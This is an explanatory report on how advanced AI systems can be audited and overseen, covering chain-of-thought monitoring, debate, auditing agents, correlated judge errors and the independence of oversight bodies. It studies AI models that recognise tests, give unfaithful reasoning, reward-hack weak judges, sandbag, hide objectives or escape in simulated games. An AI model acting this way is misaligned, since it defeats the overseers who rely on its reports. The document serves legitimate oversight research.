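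| Only by value judgement | The benefits of releasing this model justify the risks | Someone with the standing to decide |

Understanding how something works can let people check a claim by calculation instead of waiting decades to see whether it holds. Engineers can say that a new bridge will carry traffic for fifty years because they understand how steel weakens under repeated loads.

This is the best case for the sceptic's premise. A checker doesn't need understanding when a proof or an experiment is available, but when neither is, understanding may be the only alternative to waiting. If nobody understands the model, an authority that wants to know about the next five years has to extrapolate from tests or wait.

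### A ten-year plan for the economy

Suppose a government asks for a ten-year plan from a system with better economic judgement than any economist. The system recommends cutting the tax on wages by 8 percentage points, replacing the revenue with an annual 1% tax on land value, and closing two of the country's five main ports. It predicts that after ten years the typical household's income will be 25% higher than without the plan. None of the government's economists can see why the ports should close.

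The arithmetic in this plan is easy to check. If taxable wages are £500 billion a year, the tax cut costs £40 billion. If the country's land is worth £4 trillion, the new tax raises £40 billion, so the plan balances as long as nothing else changes. But buyers will pay less for land that comes with a tax bill, and how much less is a prediction. If prices fall by a fifth, the tax raises £32 billion and leaves a gap of £8 billion.

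The government could test some predictions by experiment. It could cut the wage tax in a random selection of regions and see whether employers there hire more people. The result could still mislead, because firms might move in from neighbouring regions, and that gain would not appear if the whole country cut the tax. The government could not run a comparable experiment on the ports, because a country with five of them can't close a large random sample.

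Waiting would not settle the main prediction either. Suppose incomes rise by 18% over ten years. Without the plan, they might have risen by 5% or by 20%, and nobody can rerun the decade to find out. So the table needs another row, for claims that nobody will ever be able to check with confidence. Many of the most important claims about economic policy probably belong there, including those human economists make.

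The plan also involves a choice about who should gain. A land tax would be hard on a retired couple with a small pension and a valuable house. A better forecaster can estimate how much they would lose, but voters and their representatives should decide whether younger workers' gains justify the loss.

The government can reduce the risk. It could ask the system for 50 predictions about the first year, each with a stated probability of 90%. If those probabilities are accurate, about 45 predictions should come true, and if only 30 do, the government has a good reason to stop. It could also begin with the parts of the plan that are easy to reverse and leave the ports until last. Two AI systems arguing for and against the plan might expose a weak step. But a system can be right about next year and wrong about the next decade, and one with aims of its own would have a strong reason to forecast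 well at first.

The government would have to rely on a track record to decide whether to close the ports. That trust would be based on some evidence, which is worth having, but it falls well short of an audit of the decision, so the sceptic is right about this part of the plan.

### The comparison with medicines

Regulators regularly approve medicines that nobody fully understands. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. In a typical trial, researchers assign patients at random to a medicine or a placebo. If one group does much better than chance would explain, the medicine is probably the reason, however it works. If regulators had required an explanation before approval, patients would have gone without useful treatments for decades.

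Trials can also test some claims about AI, such as whether a model helps beginners do better at a dangerous task. But the results are harder to generalize than those of a medicine trial, where the compound stays the same and people's bodies are fairly similar. A general-purpose model gets requests that no trial included, and its developer may retrain it soon after the trial.

A more serious objection is that a model, unlike a medicine, might detect signs of a test and behave better because of them. A larger trial would then only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Medical trials use placebos and hide who is getting what because patients and doctors respond to being tested, but the medicine itself acts the same way in a trial as in an ordinary prescription.

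Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison. Their software recognised official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found far higher emissions than in the laboratory. They could discover this without understanding the software because they tested the cars in conditions that it did not recognise as an official test.

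An auditor can try the same with a model, by making tests look like real use or by examining records of real use. This gets harder as models improve, because a capable model may detect clues its auditors left unknowingly. The objection therefore shows that a good test result is weaker evidence when the model is better at recognising tests, but not that an auditor must follow the model's reasoning.

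### What a model writes before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text showed how the model reached its answer, an auditor could follow at least some of the reasoning. The text can be useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents acted without permission. OpenAI said afterwards that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught them, but the system had not been running.

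A model's written reasoning can also leave out what drove its answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and check whether the model changes its answer and cites the hint as the reason. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. The paper also describes models that make a mistake in their written working and still reach the right answer without mentioning a correction, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

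Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also occurs without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer. The paper's own method also revealed cases where the written reasoning omitted important parts of a decision.

Written reasoning seems more reliable when the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model could not do the task without it, and that on other tasks a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into the reasoning affect what the model writes next, and it also links the role of the reasoning to the task's difficulty. This is mildly encouraging for auditors, because they most need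 help with the hardest tasks.

But fewer tasks now require written reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said the model could do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman note that these findings rest mainly on the developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. They want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning and enough detail about a model's design to show whether it can do complex reasoning without writing it out.

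Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model to write informative reasoning made it easier to monitor, even when it had already become harder to monitor. Nobody yet knows how well the improvement lasts through further training or holds up when a model tries to evade its monitors.

Even a complete and honest account can be hard to judge. If the system behind the economic plan wrote that it wanted to please a minister, any reader would see the problem, but a subtle mistake about shipping costs would be much easier to miss. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement on software security. They gave a jury of three AI models the code, another model's written analysis of it, that model's final answer and a reference answer.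 The jury graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

For the main model in the study, the jury's full assessment was right 42% of the time, while marking everything as correct would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Under a stricter marking scheme, it rejected almost everything. In one case, a model described a security flaw caused by special characters hidden in the middle of a piece of text. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same character, so the flaw could not occur as described.

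## Using AI systems to help human auditors

An AI jury that approves most faulty analyses can't replace a human auditor, but an AI system may still help one. For example, an economist who can't see why the two ports should close could ask a second system to look for mistakes in the case for closing them. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems, usually with help from AI.

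In an early experiment reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could chat with an unreliable language model did better on difficult tasks than the model alone, and much better than they did unaided. An assistant that is often wrong can therefore help, as long as the person notices enough of its mistakes. That gets harder when the assistant is far more knowledgeable than the person and can make wrong answers as convincing as right ones. One proposed solution is to give the person two assistants assigned to argue for opposite verdicts.

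### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with the following steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
4. One system's gain is the other's loss, and both train to win.

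In the paper's example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of each place's merits and only has to settle the last point in dispute. Because Alice's goal is to win, she should have raised any stronger objection to Bali instead of the passport.

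This reasoning depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They accept that only experiments can show where this is true.

### What a debate could settle in theory

A judge who can only check a finished answer is limited to claims that have a short proof, such as the factors of 8051. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. Irving and colleagues showed that if two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE almost certainly includes much harder problems than NP does.

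They use counting primes to show how this works. In a small version, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. In each round, Alice has to split the disputed range in half and say how many primes each half contains. Bob then picks the half where her count is wrong.

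| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 51 |

Alice now has to claim that 51 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 17. Her counts for the two halves of a range must add up to her total, so one of them must include the extra prime. Bob can keep choosing that half until Alice is making a false claim about a single number. Each round halves the range, so a debate about a billion billion numbers would take only about 60 rounds. If Alice had given the right count, Bob could not have won.

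The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half is wrong, and for a very large range he would have to do an enormous count himself. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't promise that it holds for real systems. In their own modest experiment, two programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed, and they made their case by revealing a few pixels to a classifier. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

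### Arguments too tangled to refute

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people played the debate game with human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way of finding.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any by picking a number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one, for any X, could use the answers to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. They had more trouble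 with physics questions, where they could construct dishonest arguments that even they could not tell apart from honest ones.

Suppose the case for closing the ports rests on 1,000 small claims about shipping costs, one of which is false and invalidates the whole case. The critic knows from experience that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. A judge who checks ten claims at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge would see almost the same thing if the case were sound and the critic dishonest: ten claims that hold up and a critic who insists there is a mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

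Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a part and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the ports case, Bob could roughly say that each of the 1,000 claims is 99.9% likely to be true but one of them is probably false. He doesn't have to find the false one, but Alice has to show that he is wrong about a particular claim, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the mistake is either. The paper proves that an honest Bob can, on average, avoid losing to Alice without using much more computing than she does.

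This protection makes some true claims harder to defend. Suppose a sound argument needs 100 independent claims to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. The whole argument then has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. Alice may know that every claim is true, but she gains almost nothing by proving that one of them deserved 100% instead of 99%. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences, and the protocol rejects the others even when they are true. In a safety audit, rejecting a safe system is a better mistake than approving an unsafe one, although it could be expensive for a developer whose system is safe for complicated reasons.

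Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the July 2026 version of their paper on tangled arguments that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three of them found and fixed the error.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known positive result. Two language models read a long text and argued for different answers to a question about it before a judge who could not see the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

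These judges lacked information rather than ability. Many auditors have the same problem because nobody can read a million internal documents. Two opposed assistants could help them find the pages that matter. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of the gain probably came from finding evidence rather than judging it better. Experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues in 2024 support this. When weak AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

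*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate under conditions closer to a real capability gap. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The experiments involved 507 people without expertise in these subjects, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

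The improvement is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so an auditor could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further work.

AI judges benefited much less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most of the others did not change significantly. These results give little support for replacing human judges with AI, though a developer might prefer AI judges because they are cheap and fast.

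Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, another copy of that model criticised it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

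The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate failed. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit beyond the critic's opening statement, so one good critic may be enough for this kind of work. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an auditor can test both conditions with little effort before relying on such a tool.

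Misleading rhetoric can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. When one side used misleading rhetoric, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The experiment included only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training a system to win debates would also tend to select for whatever persuades judges.

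In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with rewards from a weaker AI judge that did not have the answers. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the model also learned to act as a critic of the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the real answers.

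In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining complicated errors properly. They think debaters trained without such restrictions will probably learn to fool the judge. This is a concern for auditors even if they never train a model themselves, because a model that a developer trains against an auditor's tool may learn to pass without becoming any safer.

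### What happens as the gap widens

Most of these experiments used one or two sizes of capability gap. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the overseer's chances change as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a contest and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer whose rating for the contest is d points below its opponent's has a 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) chance of winning, which is 50% for equal players, 24% for a gap of 200 points, 9% for 400 and 1% for 800.

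Researchers used language models in four games to measure how skill at a particular contest depends on general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
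| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's large lead over the others is partly misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would pick the right side about half the time. The trends are more useful. In debate, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more from extra ability than the overseer did. Stronger attackers' backdoors worked more often but were not better hidden. An auditor should therefore prefer tests in which extra ability helps the overseer more than it helps the system. The debate result may not hold in practice, though, because the questions stayed the same as the debaters improved, and people usually give stronger systems harder work.

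The estimates in the table allow for a method called nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a built-in advantage of 300 points in some game, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the total gap in general ability is 800 points.

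- In one step of 800 points, the overseer is effectively 500 points behind and succeeds 5% of the time.
- In four steps of 200 points, it is 100 points ahead each time and wins each step with a probability of 64%. All four succeed 0.64^4, or 17%, of the time.
- In eight steps of 100 points, it wins each step with a probability of 76%, but all eight succeed only 11% of the time.

Splitting the gap into smaller steps helps up to a point. It more than triples the chance of success, but only to one in six. Engels and colleagues also found that success rates fall further as the system being overseen gets stronger. Their games are crude and their models are now old, so the exact percentages matter little, but a method that works well against a slightly better system could still fail against a much better one.

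### Agents that carry out audits

An AI system can also do the searching and testing in an audit. An auditing agent is a model that receives a target model, some tools and an instruction to look for problems, then decides what to try. In July 2025, Anthropic described three of them. The first was the investigator that repeated the human teams' search for a hidden objective. The second wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher named, and in 88% of runs its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

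The AuditBench experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues shows in more detail how an agent fails. Their agent could write about 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, before it had to list its guesses. It often ignored good tools. The best tool in the study automatically had the target continue a piece of raw text, but in two thirds of the runs where the agent could have done this itself, it never tried. It also misread evidence. One target grew more excited as a conversation went on, and the agent reported flattery even though it had summaries that directly described the growing excitement.

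Another tool gave the agent summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had already held with the target. This made the agent better at finding models that gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at finding models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Agents that had the summaries relied on them, as a busy human auditor might, and questioned the target about a third as often as agents that had none.

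How the target models were trained also affected how easy they were to audit. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although each group had the same hidden behaviours. Nobody knows which group a future frontier model would resemble, so auditors can't treat an agent's success rate on planted faults as its chance of finding a real one.

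In the blind test with three saboteurs among five models, Treutlein and colleagues also looked at what the auditing agent would have concluded alone. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three. The agent had usually flagged evidence against the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence barely affected the averages. For example, if 5 out of 400 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the other 395 score 2, the average is 2.1. The human researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

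According to *ANCHOR* (2026), existing auditing agents also underestimate catastrophic risk, because they either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get harmful results from the target. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested models that deliberately underperform and concluded that people were still better than agents at detecting them. Agents have probably improved in the year since, but few published tests compare current agents with skilled people on the same hidden faults.

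### When the auditor and the tool miss the same faults

Suppose a model has 100 faults. A human auditor finds 60 of them, and an AI tool finds 80. The number they find together depends on how many faults they both miss.

| How the misses overlap | Faults that both miss | Faults found together |
|---|---|---|
| The human finds everything the tool misses | 0 | 100 |
| The misses are independent | 40% of 20 = 8 | 92 |
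| The human misses everything the tool misses | 20 | 80 |

In the last case the human adds nothing to the tool's list, though the audit report would still mention two separate checks.

A large overlap can also make an audit look more complete than it is. Inspectors sometimes estimate the total number of faults by multiplying the lengths of two lists and dividing by the number of faults that appear on both. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which the tool finds 80 and the human finds 60. If their misses are independent, the human should find 60% of the 80 faults the tool found, which is 48. The inspector calculates 60 × 80 / 48 = 100 and correctly concludes that 8 faults are still missing, since the two lists together contain 92. But if the human misses everything the tool misses, all 60 faults the human found are also on the tool's list. The inspector then calculates 60 × 80 / 60 = 80 and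 concludes that the audit has found every fault, when 20 remain.

Adding more AI tools doesn't necessarily help, because they may miss the same faults. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, measured how much more language models' mistakes overlap than would be expected from their accuracy alone. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions should both be wrong on about 1% by chance, so if both are wrong on 5%, they share weaknesses. The study found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. If two auditing tools each find 80% of faults, but the second misses three quarters of what the first misses, together they miss 15 faults out of 100, compared with 4 if their mistakes were independent.

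Agreement between AI tools is weak evidence that they are right. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to look for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut. On a sample of 300, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. Gemini and Claude agreed closely about which solutions to flag, with a score of 0.81 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They may both have been right, but the study also found that judges miss shortcuts on problems they can't solve themselves. If that holds for audits, tools of similar ability will tend to miss the same faults in the hardest work.

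Using different models as judges helps somewhat. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate after giving some of them false beliefs. In three-member panels made of copies of one model, a lone judge with a true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with a false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%. Increasing the panels from three members to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. An auditor who can pay for more checks should probably add a different kind of checker, such as a person or a test that runs the code, before adding more copies of the same one.

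### Who audits the auditing tool

Someone also has to check the auditing tool, which may come from the company under audit. Anthropic, for example, released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model plays the users and simulates the situations, and another scores the behaviour of the model being tested. The UK AI Security Institute also made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, so a public body was relying partly on a tool from one of the companies whose models it examines.

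Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. This helps, and because Petri is open source, anyone can check its instructions for bias. But some developer still has to supply the models that act as auditor and judge, and anyone who uses Claude to judge Claude runs into the favouritism that Goel and colleagues found. A public tool also lets every developer tune its models to pass the audit.

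Auditors can answer much of the objection by testing the tool themselves. They can plant faults in a model, keep them secret from the tool's maker, and count how many the tool finds. It still matters who plants the faults. Anthropic's staff or its fellowship programme produced the July 2025 agents, AuditBench and the saboteur test, so much of the evidence about auditing tools comes from a single developer. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise naturally, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

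### Whether auditors lose their skill

People who rely on a tool may also lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts expertise as part of an organisation's capacity for oversight, alongside staff time and monitoring tools. An auditing office could therefore buy better tools and still become less capable of oversight if its staff lose expertise.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that experts who use AI tools may become worse at working without them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) reports on four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the tool, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something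 else may have changed at the same time. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of people who audit AI systems, and they have not had AI tools for long.

Human auditors still need the skills they may lose by relying on auditing agents, because the agents are neither reliable nor easy to check. Calculators are both, so accountants' audits are no worse even though few accountants can do long division quickly. In the saboteur test, two of the three saboteurs would have gone undetected if nobody had read the transcripts, and a person who has only ever read an agent's summaries may not know what to look for in a transcript.

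The earlier arithmetic suggests that losing independence is worse than losing skill. If the human auditor's success rate drops from 60% to 40% but the misses stay independent of the tool's, the two still find 88% of faults, down from 92%. If the auditor keeps the skill but starts to trust the tool whenever it reports nothing, the two find only 80%. Auditors can guard against both losses by working through some cases without the tool and writing down their verdicts before they see its report. Planting faults in those cases would also show whether the auditors are getting worse.

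## How to design an independent oversight body

A skilled auditor with good tools is of little use if the company it audits can replace it with a more agreeable one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely decide who tests their systems and who pays for the tests. Nearly every proposal for a new oversight body promises independence from the companies, but nobody can check that promise without first breaking it into parts.

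### What Enron could do to its auditor

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron had a lot of influence over Andersen, even though Andersen was formally a third-party auditor with qualified staff and a reputation to lose.

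| Part of independence | What to check | Andersen and Enron |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Where the fee comes from, and how much the auditor depends on it | Enron paid about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit |
| Who chooses | Whether the company can shop around | Enron chose Andersen |
| Who may publish | Whether the auditor can release findings without permission | Andersen's formal opinions were public, but its partners' private doubts were not |
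| Who can dismiss | Whether an unwelcome finding can cost the auditor the job | After Enron complained, Andersen took a specialist who had objected to Enron's accounting off its affairs |
| How staff move | Whether auditors hope to work for the company, or used to | Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen |

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep the client.

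Oversight rules should limit how much an auditor earns from any one client, and the limit should probably apply to the people who sign the report as well as to their firm. Brundage and colleagues mention limits of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which other fields use. Andersen would have been well under either limit, since the $52 million Enron paid it was about 0.6% of its worldwide revenue of over $9 billion. But the partners in Houston who ran the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

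In frontier AI, the same rule could exclude honest specialists, because there are few developers. An audit firm with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

Rules about staff involve a similar trade-off, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a frontier developer and own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and let its recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the board, and setting a legal limit on the proportion of staff with an industry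 background.

A public body also needs protection from the government, since a minister who has promised voters cheap AI services may not want their faults exposed. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Andrew Tutt, 2017) favoured an agency like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the president could not dismiss without good cause. An appeals court had already ruled against that protection when the article came out, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2020. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several governments the power to appoint and remove members of an oversight board, so that no single government controls it.

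### Auditors who could not be fired

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat can show what would have happened under different rules, which scandals can't. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to pay for a yearly audit. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution, and report to both the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. For most plants, this was less than it cost to take and analyse the measurements, and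 some auditors evidently didn't take them.

The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. They sent a technical team to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
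4. In the second year, they linked the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and the difference remained when researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two sets, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

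Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The regulator saves its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

Because the researchers made all four changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed, although they found some evidence that accuracy pay helped by itself. A pool and random assignment would be easy to copy for AI audits, but nobody knows how well they would work without the other changes. Checking an auditor's accuracy would be harder for AI than for pollution, which has a true value that a second team can measure at the same place two weeks later. Someone could likewise rerun an AI auditor's tests on the same version of a model, but no second measurement can show whether the auditor was right that a risk is acceptable.

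Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry-wide levy. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But they care mainly about losses they would have to pay for, and insurance policies may not cover the worst AI disasters. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

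### The power to stop something, and the knowledge to use it

An oversight body also needs staff who can judge the evidence, and legal powers to enter a developer's premises, compel evidence and stop a release. A body can easily end up with only some of these. The European Union's AI Act, for example, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the panel can raise concerns but has no independent power to compel access or make anyone act on its findings.

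The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX and to ground it once it was flying, but it was not independent enough of Boeing. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.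 In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

An ordinary aerospace engineer who knew that one bad sensor could keep forcing the nose down would have objected. The FAA had delegated the work partly for the sensible reason that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than its own staff did. AI developers also know their systems better than their regulators do, so regulators will be at least as tempted to delegate. After the crashes, Congress gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees could do this work and made it illegal to pressure them. But the second crash also happened because the FAA did not act on a number it had calculated itself.

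### Six designs

The main proposals differ in who examines the AI system, who pays for the work, and what the body can do about a bad result.

| Design | Who examines the system | Who pays | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval agency | Officials, using the developer's studies | Not settled | Refuse to allow a release |
| Accident investigator | Public investigators, after something goes wrong | The legislature | Demand evidence and publish recommendations |
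| Licensed private regulators | A private firm that the developer chooses | The developer | Impose fines and requirements |
| Audit standards board | Auditors who follow the board's methods | Not settled | Define what a proper audit involves |
| Supervisor of auditors | Private auditors, whose work the supervisor inspects | Several sources | Ban an auditor |
| Public testers | Government employees | Mostly taxpayers | Whatever the law grants, which may be nothing |

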